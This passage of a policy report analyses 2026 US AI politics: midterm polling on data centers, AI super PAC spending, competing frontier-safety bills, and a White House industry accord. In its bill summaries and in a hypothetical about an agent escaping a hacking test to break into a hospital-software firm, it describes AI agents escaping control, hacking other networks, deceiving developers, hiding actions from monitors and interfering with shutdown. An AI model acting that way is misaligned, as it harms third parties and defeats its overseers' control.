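| AP Voter Poll, voters | November | How important were AI data centers to your vote for Congress? | About a quarter "crucial" | KSL |
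| Cygnal, a Republican firm | After the election | What drove your vote? | 1% AI, the lowest of the options | Mills |

In the NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor, the sum of the two answers in the table. Politicians and reporters quoted this figure more than any other after the election. The question asked about AI and data centers together, so the poll doesn't show how many of these voters were thinking about extinction and how many about their electricity bills.

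The 56% and Cygnal's 1% probably differ because the polls used different questions. In the exit poll, voters could call AI a major factor alongside gas prices, corruption and health care. Cygnal seems to have asked for the main reason for a person's vote, and almost nobody would name AI ahead of the cost of living. In the AP poll, about a quarter of voters gave the strongest answer, close to NBC's result, but far more considered the cost of living or government corruption highly important. KSL concluded that data centers had not been a particularly motivating issue.

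Joel Thayer, who runs a technology policy group, told Broadband Breakfast in October that he expected gas and grocery prices to matter more to most people than AI policy or the location of data centers. A Marquette poll in Wisconsin found strong opposition to data centers, but they ranked below the cost of living, immigration and the economy among voters' concerns. For many voters the issues overlapped, since electricity bills are part of the cost of living. A campaign against data centers could therefore win votes from people whose main concern was not AI.

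Polls commissioned by advocacy groups call for more caution. Climate Power, which campaigns on climate change, commissioned an exit poll from Hart Research that gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on data centers among battleground voters, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). Climate Power has an interest in that result because it wants politicians to fight data centers.

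The poll most relevant to the concerns behind the safety bill was published by AP-NORC in October. It found that most adults thought AI was developing too fast, which is close to what Amodei and Altman were saying in September. But people can hold this view because of their jobs or their children's schoolwork as well as catastrophic risk, and it may not affect how they vote.

### The AI industry's campaign money

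AI companies and their investors had prepared for the election well before data centers became so unpopular. They mostly used super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. The two main super PAC networks supported different laws.

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 and had received about $126 million by late October 2026, according to Truthdig's *Data Center Group Spent Millions to Influence Ohio Election*. Most of it came from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI, and the firm's two founders. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million between them. The network wants national AI standards instead of separate state rules.

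Its rival, Public First, supports stricter regulation and opposes federal attempts to freeze state laws without adequate federal safeguards, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that an associated nonprofit, Public First Action, raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. Anthropic required that its donations not be used on elections, though Amodei gave $1 million of his own money to the network.

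Much of their advertising did not mention AI. One commercial repeated Trump's praise for a Utah Republican, and another called an Oregon Democrat a fighter against drug companies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026). The aim was apparently to help elect friendly members of Congress, not to change voters' minds about AI.

The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an analysis of federal election records published by The Intercept on October 29. They spent $21.3 million of this in one Democratic primary in Manhattan, for or against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-sponsored New York's RAISE Act. The side favoring regulation spent more, about $13.2 million to the other's $8.2 million, according to totals collected by HR NEWS (2026). Bores lost in June by about four points, but the attacks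 had also made him much better known, so it is hard to say whether they hurt him.

The networks cut back sharply for the general election. Sledge calculated that only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general election races. The percentage looks especially small because the total includes primary spending, but the sums were small too. HR NEWS, summarizing the same analysis, puts Leading the Future's spending at $7.4 million, less than a third of it in competitive races, although the network still had $34 million. Public First had spent $1.1 million by October 26. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much the public despised data centers. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* reports that Brockman also backed out of giving another $25 million in September.

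Unpopularity is a good explanation for the retreat but may not be the only one. In a safe seat, the primary decides who goes to Congress, and a few million dollars buys more influence in that primary than in a general election like Ohio's, where spending passed $500 million.

The 5% figure also leaves out some of the industry's spending. Build American AI, a nonprofit tied to Leading the Future, told Axios it had about $50 million (*AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states*, 2026). It spent more than $5 million on advertisements praising data centers in Ohio, Wisconsin and Kansas, though the Ohio advertisements did not endorse a Senate candidate. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that a new super PAC linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Graham in South Carolina in the last weeks of the campaign. Graham lost,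 as did two House candidates in competitive districts whom the network had backed with more than $500,000 each, but dozens of the network's safer choices won.

Groups favoring regulation did well, though they backed many likely winners. By the summer, Public First Action had supported candidates in 11 races, and all of them except Bores had won, according to an article posted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. The Guardrails Alliance, which Brookings describes as organized by rank-and-file employees of the leading AI companies, spent over $1 million against each of two House candidates, a California incumbent and a Montana Republican, and both lost.

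After these results, senators considering an AI safety law had less reason to fear that the AI industry would spend money to defeat them. That threat had worked for the cryptocurrency industry, whose super PAC spent heavily against unfriendly candidates in 2024. Most of the reassurance came with the November 3 election, too late to affect the September negotiations.

### Whether the pressure reached the safety bill

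Husted, one of the most endangered Republicans in the country, put his effort into a bill about electricity costs, in line with the advice in his party's memo. If voter anger had been pushing Republicans toward the Senate draft, the senators most at risk should have been among the first to take it up. The Senate also held a recorded vote on the electricity bill the day after the stall in the safety talks became public.

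The pressure may have given Democrats another reason to wait on AI safety. Anger over data centers was helping their candidates, and Democrats had little to gain from letting Republicans take credit for any action on AI.

The next test came on November 9, when the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance the energy permitting bill, formally the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act. Shelley Moore Capito, a West Virginia Republican, and other senators had introduced it in September. Crowell & Moring noted that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees the transmission of electricity between states, would have to write the bill's protections for customers.

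This was 16 more votes than the Ratepayer Protection Act had received, but not all of the increase was due to the election. The Democrats' main complaint about Husted's bill was that it only asked states to consider protections, whereas the new bill would order a federal agency to create them. Changes to permitting also have supporters who care little about AI. With the election over, Democrats no longer had to worry about helping Husted.

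Neither the permitting changes nor the customer protections address AI model safety. The vote shows that senators from both parties could agree quickly, and by a wide margin, on something related to data centers. It does not show that 60 senators would support testing requirements for frontier models, and there was no similar vote on the Senate draft in November.

After the election, there was some movement on AI safety in the House, where members of both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in November. Lau and colleagues report that more than two dozen members had joined. The caucus plans to help write AI bills and to respond when AI systems malfunction.

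Politicians may also draw a broader conclusion from the results than the polls justify. In October Blair Levin, a former chief of staff at the Federal Communications Commission, told Broadband Breakfast he thought that if Brown won and Abbott lost, everyone else in politics would decide that the revolt against AI and data centers was real. Both happened. A senator who believes that voters punished Husted and Abbott over AI has a reason to support a safety bill, even if most of those voters were thinking about the price of gas.

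## The competing bills

In autumn 2026, at least five Senate alternatives to the bill expected from Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar would have required developers to test their models, let officials stop a dangerous one, or held companies responsible for damage. Anthropic was showing another bill to congressional offices. Sanders and Casar wanted a permanent ban on systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance, according to WLRN. Cantwell's October framework, which was not yet a bill, included an emergency line to China for serious AI incidents, MeriTalk reported.

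### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, was the most detailed of the bills. It had three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on July 23 (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). On September 17 Obernolte said he hoped for a hearing in November. He thought the House could then combine the bill with others the Science Committee had already approved and vote on the package in December (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

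The duties grow with the size of the company. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has three tiers, with revenue and spending counted over the previous three years:

- Any company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or started to, must publish a report on each new model by the time it releases it. It must also tell the Commerce Department about serious safety incidents.
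- A company with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending must also publish a safety framework and follow it. Every year it must hire an outside auditor to check that it has done so. Every three months it must send the department a summary of the risks from using its own models internally.
- A company with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending must also hire a licensed "independent verification organization."

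An auditor checks whether a company followed its own framework, while a verification organization judges whether the framework is good enough. For example, a company's framework might call for testing once a year whether its models can help make a biological weapon. The company would pass the audit by running that test, even if its models changed every two months, but the verification organization could tell it to test more often.

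A verification organization would report at least twice a year and have access to the company's staff, systems and unredacted records. The company would have 14 days to explain in writing how it would fix any weaknesses, and the organization would then have a week to say whether the fixes are adequate. If the organization found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to notify the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

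The bill would make these organizations almost immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe. A victim could sue only for death or serious physical injury, and only in cases of willful misconduct. The Commerce Department would therefore be the main check on these organizations. It could revoke an organization's license, for example if a model the organization had approved turned out to be too dangerous.

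A developer would have to report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had occurred. If lives were at immediate risk, the developer would have 24 hours to tell the police or another law enforcement agency. Reportable incidents include theft of a model's weights, loss of control over a model, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

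The strongest power would let the commerce secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The risk must be of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage. It must also arise in one of three ways: the model helps someone with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon; it commits a cyberattack or a serious crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight; or it escapes its developer's or user's control.

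The secretary could first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgment, without warning the company if the danger left no time. That order would last up to 45 days. A final order would require written findings and last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only on new findings. Violating an order could cost a company $10 million a day, and a person who willfully violated one could face ten years in prison.

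Except on constitutional claims, courts could not review a provisional order until the secretary had issued a final one. If the secretary let the provisional order lapse instead, the company could lose a month and a half of sales without a judge ever examining the evidence. The bill limits this by barring a second provisional order on the same facts. A court could overturn a final order only if it was unlawful or arbitrary, which is a lenient test for the government.

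The bill has two other weaknesses. The Commerce Department could raise the 10^26 threshold but not lower it, so if developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing power, the department could not extend the law to them. The bill would also take effect slowly. The department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and the largest companies would then have a year from the first license to hire a verification organization, so companies might not have to undergo a first assessment until more than 18 months after enactment.

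### Two bills on testing before release

In a September 2026 letter, Hawley and Blumenthal asked for a vote on a 2025 bill, S. 2938, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Solender linked to. They cited the summer's swarms of hacking agents and argued that "industry-led evaluations are not enough," but the bill was written well before those incidents.

The bill would create an evaluation program in the Department of Energy, which runs some of the world's most powerful supercomputers and has experts in national security research. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, any developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part and, on request, hand over code, training data and model weights. The department would attack the model with methods at least as good as those it expected real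 attackers to use. It would look for signs of dangers including loss of control, scheming by the model and usefulness to foreign adversaries.

A developer that refused to cooperate could not release the model, even as a free download, and would pay at least $1 million a day for violating the ban. As Biometric Update describes it, though, the ban depends only on whether the developer cooperates, so a company that handed over everything could release its model even after an alarming report. The program was meant partly to gather evidence for stronger rules. Within 360 days the energy secretary would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight, which could include licensing. If the tests suggested that superintelligence was coming, the department would also have to draw up options that could include nationalization. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

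Daniel Ho of Stanford University thought testing before release was important but insufficient, because some dangers appear only in use. Ho also wanted companies to report harmful events, but the bill has no standing system for such reports.

The AI Safety Board bill from Warner, Schatz and Kim would partly fill this gap because it combines access to models before release with incident reports. In an interview with Grube (2026) for *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue*, Schatz argued that AI agents were already escaping and doing real harm.

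Warner also had an older bill, S. 5061, which is easy to confuse with this one. PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026) reports that S. 5061 would make developers give their model weights to the National Security Agency at least 21 days before release. The autumn bill gave that role to a new board in the Commerce Department and lengthened the period to 45 days. Companies would probably accept a civilian board more readily than a spy agency. But Cruz objected to giving the Commerce Department more authority.

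### Kill switches and liability for hacking

The AI Kill Switch Act from Lieu and Moran gives the Department of Homeland Security the main role. The Hugging Face attack did not inspire the bill, although the sponsors cited it when they announced the bill on July 23. Virtualization & Cloud Review (2026) pointed out that the posted draft is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. By August 6, Lieu was telling CNBC that Congress had to pass the bill that year because advanced models were already hacking other companies (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026).

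The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers AI systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power, if a company earns at least $500 million a year from them and offers them to others through an online service. The company would have to be able to cut off individual users, stop a system from running and shut it down altogether. It would also have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days.

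Covered incidents include loss of control, a system hiding its actions from monitoring, and a system interfering with an instruction to shut down, even if they cause no damage. Unintended conduct by a system also counts if it kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. After determining that an incident had occurred, the homeland security secretary could order the company to take proportionate action, from suspending some accounts to a complete shutdown. The company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours and could go to a federal appeals court within 60 days, but it would have to obey in the meantime or risk a fine of up to $20 million a day.

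The FRONTIER Act, the House bill from Obernolte and Trahan, lets an official intervene before a disaster, but only a very large one. The Kill Switch Act complements it by letting an official respond to much smaller incidents, though only after they have happened.

Kennedy's Senate bill, which Anews identified as the AI Emergency Button Act, would let the companies control the switch, so no official could force them to use it. Another House proposal, the Stop Rogue AI Act, was even milder. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, wanted NIST to write guidelines on how organizations should track AI agents and verify who built them, according to WLRN.

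Hawley took a different approach in the AI Agent Accountability Act, which he announced in early October with Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat. The bill builds on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. That law was written for human hackers and usually requires proof that someone meant to get into a computer without permission. If an AI agent breaks in without being told to, prosecutors may find no person who meant to do it.

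The bill would close that gap in two ways, MeriTalk reported. A person or company that knowingly ran an agent would be responsible if the agent recklessly caused hacking damage. A developer would face civil and criminal liability if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack and failed to add reasonable safeguards. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could also sue to stop the hacking. Murphy said the bill would force the heads of AI companies to develop AI responsibly or "face prison time."

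Liability needs no new agency and no threshold for computing power. It also leaves companies to work out which safeguards are reasonable. The Senate draft's duty of care had the same problem, but under a liability law a judge or jury would answer the question after the damage. A badly designed law could also discourage testing, because a developer that tests its model for hacking skills creates proof that it knew the model could hack. The phrase "had reason to know" reduces the incentive to avoid testing, because a company could not escape liability by not looking.

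### Anthropic's draft

In June, Anthropic called on Congress to require independent safety tests and give the government power to block or delay dangerous models. The company argued that transparency was no longer enough because AI was improving quickly, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. It also opposed overriding state laws unless the federal law was at least as strong as Anthropic's plan. Quartz (2026) reported that the plan would cover models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold, if their developers had more than $500 million in AI revenue or spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development.

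The October draft turned these ideas into a bill. Developers would test their models, publish safety plans, report major incidents to the Commerce Department and protect whistleblowers, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). To explain which developers would be covered, the law firm refers only to the June plan, so the draft's own thresholds may differ.

Outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically examine each developer and its models. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result, and an evaluator that found an imminent danger would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing its assessment, CNA reported. The department could then ask a judge of the federal district court in Washington, D.C., to suspend the model, which no other part of the government could do.

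The judge could do so only for a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

There is a good case for such a narrow power. A government that can halt a company's main product can also threaten to do so to punish a critic or help a favored competitor, and the threat may work without an order. Having to persuade a judge would make officials produce evidence before they acted. Sending every case to one court would let its judges build some expertise. Federal judges can also act quickly, issuing temporary restraining orders within a day when the danger is urgent. A high threshold protects research and ordinary products from officials who are merely nervous about AI.

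Critics saw a regulated company choosing the conditions under which the government could stop it. Baker Botts noted that none of the incidents AI companies had recently disclosed had caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. The government might still use the power, because the draft requires only a risk of such harm. But the risk must be imminent, which could be the greater obstacle. Someone using a model to develop a biological weapon might need months of laboratory work, so the government could foresee a catastrophe long before it could call one imminent. By then, the person might no longer need the model.

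The figures are weak evidence of self-dealing. The FRONTIER Act, which members of Congress introduced three months earlier, uses the same figures, 50 people and $1 billion, and Baker Botts traces some of the language in Anthropic's draft to California law. The House bill also lets companies pay their auditors if the fee does not depend on the findings, gives evaluators 72 hours to report an imminent danger, and bars other officials from suspending models on the same grounds. Anthropic's draft looks much like the House bill, except that it gives the secretary's role to a judge.

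The remaining differences mostly favor developers. The House bill's list of dangers includes chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons and crimes that a model commits on its own, and its evaluators need a license that the government can revoke. Registration is a weaker control than licensing if it only means being added to a list. Even with a ban on fees tied to results, an evaluator has a reason to please the company, because it hopes to be hired again the next year. Accounting firms and credit-rating agencies have the same problem.

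Anthropic's own June plan was also broader. It named a fourth danger, the use of AI to speed up AI development, which accounts of the October draft do not list among the grounds for blocking a model. Coxon had resigned over this danger, and Amodei had cited it in calling for a slowdown. The omission may have been practical, since a judge would struggle to decide when faster research becomes an imminent threat to life. But it meant the company's bill gave the government no clear way to act on the company's most prominent warning until a model became dangerous in some other way.

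### The proposals side by side

| Proposal | Who is covered | What triggers action | Who decides | What they can order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Developers training models above 10^26 operations, with more duties for larger companies | Imminent risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Commerce secretary, with court review later | Suspension or limits on development, release or internal use |
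| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Developers of models above 10^26 operations | A model crossing the threshold | Energy Department | Access for testing, with no release unless the developer cooperates |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Companies earning at least $500 million a year from systems built with over $100 million of computing | Loss of control, concealment or other covered incident outside testing | Homeland security secretary | Anything from suspending accounts to full shutdown |
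| AI Agent Accountability Act | Operators and developers of AI agents | Hacking by an agent | Courts, in cases that include suits by attorneys general | An end to the hacking, damages, criminal penalties |
| Warner-Schatz-Kim bill | Companies building frontier models | A planned release or a safety incident | AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department | Access 45 days before release, compliance with standards |
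| Anthropic's draft | The largest developers | Imminent risk at the FRONTIER Act's level, from three named sources | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Suspension of a model |

### An agent breaks into another company

Suppose an AI company with $20 billion in annual revenue is testing the hacking skills of an unreleased model, which it trained with more than 10^26 operations. An agent running on the model escapes the test environment and breaks into the network of a firm that makes software for hospitals. The firm has to shut down its systems for three days and loses $40 million. Nobody is hurt. Assume each bill is fully in force.

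Before the break-in, the FRONTIER Act would do the most because it covers internal use. The company would already be sending the government summaries of internal risks, and a verification organization with access to its records could notice that the test environment was connected to the internet. Evaluators under Anthropic's draft might notice too, depending on what their periodic reviews cover.

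Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the Energy Department could ask for the model, but the department's tests might come after the company's own. The board in Warner's bill would not be entitled to access until 45 days before release, and release could be months away. The Kill Switch Act would require the company to have a working way to shut the system down. The AI Agent Accountability Act would set no advance requirements, but the company might build a safer test to avoid prosecution.

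These powers can help during the break-in only if someone notices it, and OpenAI did not learn of the Hugging Face attack for a week. Even if the government found out in time, the commerce secretary could issue an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act only if the attack threatened to grow into a catastrophe. An attack without human oversight is the kind of event that could qualify, but a $40 million loss is far too small. The secretary would have a much stronger case if the agent were moving from the software firm into hospitals' systems. Under Anthropic's draft, the department would have to make a similar case to a judge.

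The Kill Switch Act has no such minimum for loss of control, so it looks like the best fit. But its definition of a covered incident excludes "red-teaming or other structured testing." The company could argue that the agent was taking a structured test the whole time. The government could answer that the test ended when the agent left its controlled environment and entered someone else's network. The government's reading makes more sense, since the exception presumably exists to let companies safely provoke bad behavior in a laboratory. Still, the bill does not define "other structured testing," so the two sides could end up disputing its meaning during an emergency. The ambiguity is relevant to the sponsors' leading example, the Hugging Face attack, which came out of a test.

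The bill also may not cover unreleased models. It applies to a company that offers "such technology" to others and earns $500 million a year from it. If a court applied that definition to each model separately, a model that had never had a customer would fall outside the law.

Under the AI Agent Accountability Act, an attorney general could ask a court to stop the company from running the agent.

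After the break-in, the company would have 72 hours to report under the FRONTIER Act if the escape counts as loss of control, a term the bill does not define. The government could then order an extra assessment of the company's safeguards. The deadline would be 15 days under the Kill Switch Act, unless the testing exception applied. Under Warner's bill it would be 30 days, or 72 hours for an imminent threat to national security. Anthropic's draft also requires reports of major incidents, but the Hawley-Blumenthal bill does not.

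Requiring reports to Washington would not compensate the software firm for the $40 million it lost. The AI Agent Accountability Act is the only one of these bills mainly concerned with making the AI company liable for that loss. The company was testing the model's hacking skills, so it could hardly deny that it had reason to know about them. The case would depend on whether its safeguards were reasonable, and an accidental internet connection would be hard to defend.

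The Hawley-Blumenthal and Warner bills would have their main effect later, when the company wants to release the model. The government would get to examine the model before the public could use it.

The answers change if a small developer has already released the model and one of its customers is running the agent. The Kill Switch Act's testing exception would no longer matter, but the developer might earn too little for that law to cover it. If the model was also trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, the FRONTIER Act and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would not apply. The AI Agent Accountability Act could still cover both the customer and the developer, because the reported version has no minimum size.

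### What the differences meant for the Senate draft

Agreement was closest on disclosure and outside audits. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, told a September conference that both large AI developers and safety advocates supported transparency and third-party auditing, Saxena reported. The three senators could have borrowed language on both subjects from the House bill. But a bill limited to disclosure would have left out what many Democrats wanted most. Thune's version made testing before release optional, while Warner's bill and the bipartisan Hawley-Blumenthal bill made government access to models mandatory. Democrats could therefore cite Hawley as a Republican who had gone further than Thune.

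When Gold reported in September that the negotiators disagreed over how far to go, the other bills already differed widely on who could stop a model. The House bill gave that power to the commerce secretary and the Kill Switch Act gave it to the homeland security secretary, while Kennedy left the decision to the companies. The Senate negotiators were still debating the role of federal courts, according to Reuters, and Cruz wanted judges involved. One possible compromise was to let the secretary suspend a model for a few days and require a judge's approval to extend the suspension. That would have kept the House bill's speed while addressing the main objection to its 45-day orders. There is no report that the senators considered it.

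Anthropic's draft might have helped here, since it included the compulsory evaluations Democrats wanted and the judge Cruz wanted. But Hawley had said at the September 30 hearing that companies should not write the rules, and a proposal from a company facing regulation was unlikely to win over senators who agreed with him. Commentary on the Newsquawk page suggested that the senators' dispute with Anthropic could delay their bill until the next session or reduce it to a disclosure law.

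The competing bills also gave senators other legislation to support. Hawley, Blumenthal, Murphy, Warner, Schatz, Kim and Kennedy had all sponsored or cosponsored alternatives. Any of them could have voted for the Senate draft as a first step, and some of the bills could have become amendments to it. But a senator with a stricter bill could also oppose the draft without seeming to oppose AI safety, which weakened the argument that a modest law was better than none.

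The Kill Switch Act was the easiest bill to separate from these disputes. It does not override state safety laws, so its supporters did not have to settle preemption first. MeriTalk reported that Lieu also stressed that the bill would not dictate how companies build their models. Members who wanted to pass something before January could use it to act on runaway agents and leave the Senate draft's hardest questions to the next Congress.

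## The president's position and the votes a law would need

On September 14, two days after Amodei's essay, President Trump called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax" in a post on his social media site, WLRN reported. AI stocks had fallen worldwide that day after the executives' call for a slower pace. Trump also said the government already had adequate authority to regulate and prosecute technology companies. Reuters took this as a hint that he would not sign new rules for AI, and considered the Senate draft unlikely to become law even if Congress approved it.

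Trump's claim about existing law is only partly right. The main federal hacking law is poorly suited to break-ins by AI agents, and sharing new models under his June order was voluntary.

Thune was more hopeful, telling Kight in September that he believed Trump was willing to listen on guardrails. Thune had reason to sound hopeful about his own bill, but a majority leader also has little reason to spend months on one that a president of his own party is sure to veto.

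### The accord of September 29

Two weeks after the "hoax" post, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a one-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. That day, Trump also ordered federal agencies to use the term "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence." Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft's Satya Nadella was among several executives who attended but did not sign.

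The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the text, which has four layers of "controls and audits":

- Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use. The controls cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
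- An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes the same check.
- An independent committee of the company's board oversees the work and receives the reports.

The accord covers some dangers that Cruz left out when he described the Senate draft, including hacking by AI agents. But it gives the government almost no role. Officials would not test models, receive incident reports or have the power to block a release. Business Standard's *US AI accord* pointed out that there is no common government-appointed auditor or single testing method.

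The outside auditor checks only whether the controls are "operating as intended," so weak controls would pass if they worked as designed. The accord has no counterpart to the FRONTIER Act's verification organizations, which would judge the safeguards themselves.

Trump called the accord "morally binding." At Hawley's hearing the next day, Blumenthal answered that companies could choose to stop being "morally bound," Krishnan reported. The accord has no enforcement mechanism of its own. Other laws might allow limited enforcement, since the Federal Trade Commission can sue a company that advertises a safeguard it doesn't have, and investors can sue over false statements. But neither could stop a company from openly dropping its auditor.

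Deadlines came more than two months later, on December 3, when members of the administration's AI task force met the companies. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by December 31. By then they are also to announce a process for controls that keep models out of systems they should not enter. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by January 31, 2027. The commitment about the boards is less firm. Each company "will aim to have" its independent committee meet by January 31 to review compliance. CNA mentions no penalty for missing a date.

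### Whether the accord replaced a law or prepared one

The signatories disagreed about what the accord meant. David Sacks, the White House adviser, said on X that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety, while Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The text is consistent with both views because it says the four layers might later become binding rules.

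Everett and Gold reported the stall in the Senate before five o'clock that morning, ahead of the White House meeting, so the accord did not cause it. The accord probably did make the stall easier to accept, because Republican senators who were about to leave for the campaign could now point to signed promises from the biggest companies. Democrats were not satisfied. Kim, a sponsor of the bill Cruz had just blocked, said at the hearing that voluntary measures were not enough to protect critical infrastructure.

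The accord may eventually make one part of a law, compulsory audits, easier to pass. A company that has hired an outside auditor by the end of the year will find it hard to argue that such audits are unworkable. It may even want Congress to impose the same cost on rivals that did not sign. The January 31 deadline falls four weeks after the new Congress convenes, so senators will be able to ask who met it.

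The accord does much less for the power to block a dangerous model, which the Senate negotiators had found harder to settle.

### The case for speed

Trump bases his argument against regulation on competition. Basu reported that on the day of the accord, he vowed not to "stifle" a technology that he says will eclipse the Industrial Revolution. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) adds that he sees AI as critical to global competition and as an engine of the stock market. Compulsory testing can delay a release, which gives Chinese developers time if they face no similar delay. The country that leads in AI may gain a military and economic advantage that is hard to reverse.

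Voluntary controls can take effect sooner than legal requirements. The companies are supposed to have auditors three months after signing, whereas the FRONTIER Act's first outside assessments might come more than 18 months after enactment. A company can also change its own controls faster than Congress can amend a statute.

But this is mainly an argument against slow or badly designed rules. Government experts could test a model during the weeks when the company runs its own tests, adding little delay. The argument also applies less to the Senate draft than to its rivals, because Thune's version left testing before release optional.

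Trump's tone softened in November. Early that month he said "I don't mind guardrails," provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed to be managed carefully but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation," according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

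The two statements are consistent if Trump's idea of a guardrail is something like the accord. He might then accept a bill with reporting duties and optional tests. A bill that let the commerce secretary send in auditors and stop a release would be much harder to present as anything other than regulation. Trump wants a federal override of state AI laws, which he cannot get by executive order, so a bill that included one would give him a reason to sign.

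### The draft after election day

Cruz said in September that any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session. As of December 4, a month after the election, there was no public sign that the three senators' draft had been marked up, introduced or published. On November 18, Crowell & Moring surveyed the frontier safety proposals likely to matter in the new Congress and did not include the draft. AP reported on December 4 that several bills and discussion drafts had circulated at the Capitol in recent weeks, with no clear consensus on which ideas would survive, but its article did not mention the three senators' draft.

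Cruz said in November that he hoped for common ground in the next Congress and that bipartisan conversations about next year were already under way, WFTV reported. He seems to have stopped counting on passing a bill in December.

Even a sudden agreement would leave little time. The Constitution gives the president ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto a bill. If Congress adjourns before then, an unsigned bill dies and Congress cannot override. Because this Congress ends on January 3, Trump could block any bill that reached him after about December 22 by not signing it.

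The draft is also losing its lead Democrat, Klobuchar, who was elected governor of Minnesota on November 3. CBS News' *Governor-elect Amy Klobuchar indicates she'll appoint her temporary U.S. Senate successor* (2026) reports that she plans to choose her successor. She can do so if she stays in the Senate until she becomes governor in January. According to FOX 9's *What happens to Amy Klobuchar's US Senate seat* (2026), a special election in November 2027 will then fill the seat until January 2031.

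Klobuchar had been running for governor since January 2026, so everyone in the talks knew she might have left the Senate by 2027. This gave her a reason to finish the bill in 2026 that other Democrats did not share. It may help explain why she pushed for quick action while many of her colleagues preferred to wait, though no source describes it as a factor.

### Counting votes in the new Congress

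From January, Democrats will have 56 Senate seats, including those of independents who sit with them, and Republicans will have 44. In the House, Lau and colleagues counted at least 259 Democrats and 173 Republicans on December 1. That leaves three of the 435 seats unaccounted for, so Democrats could have as many as 262.

| Step | Votes needed if every member votes | Democrats | Republicans needed |
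|---|---|---|---|
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Pass the Senate | 51 | 56 | 0 |
| Pass the House | 218 | 259 to 262 | 0 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 259 to 262 | 28 to 31 |

The last column assumes that every Democrat votes yes, in which case the sponsors need four Republicans. Four Republicans (Thune, Cruz, Hawley and Kennedy) sponsored or negotiated AI safety bills in 2026, but they did not support the same bill. Hawley wants the compulsory testing that Thune's version left out, and Kennedy would leave the off switch with the companies. A weaker bill might win all four but lose some Democrats. If five Democrats voted no, the sponsors would need nine Republicans.

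Klobuchar's departure could also matter briefly. The rule requires three-fifths of sitting senators, which still rounds up to 60 when there are only 99. Until her successor took office, Democrats would have 55 votes and need five Republicans.

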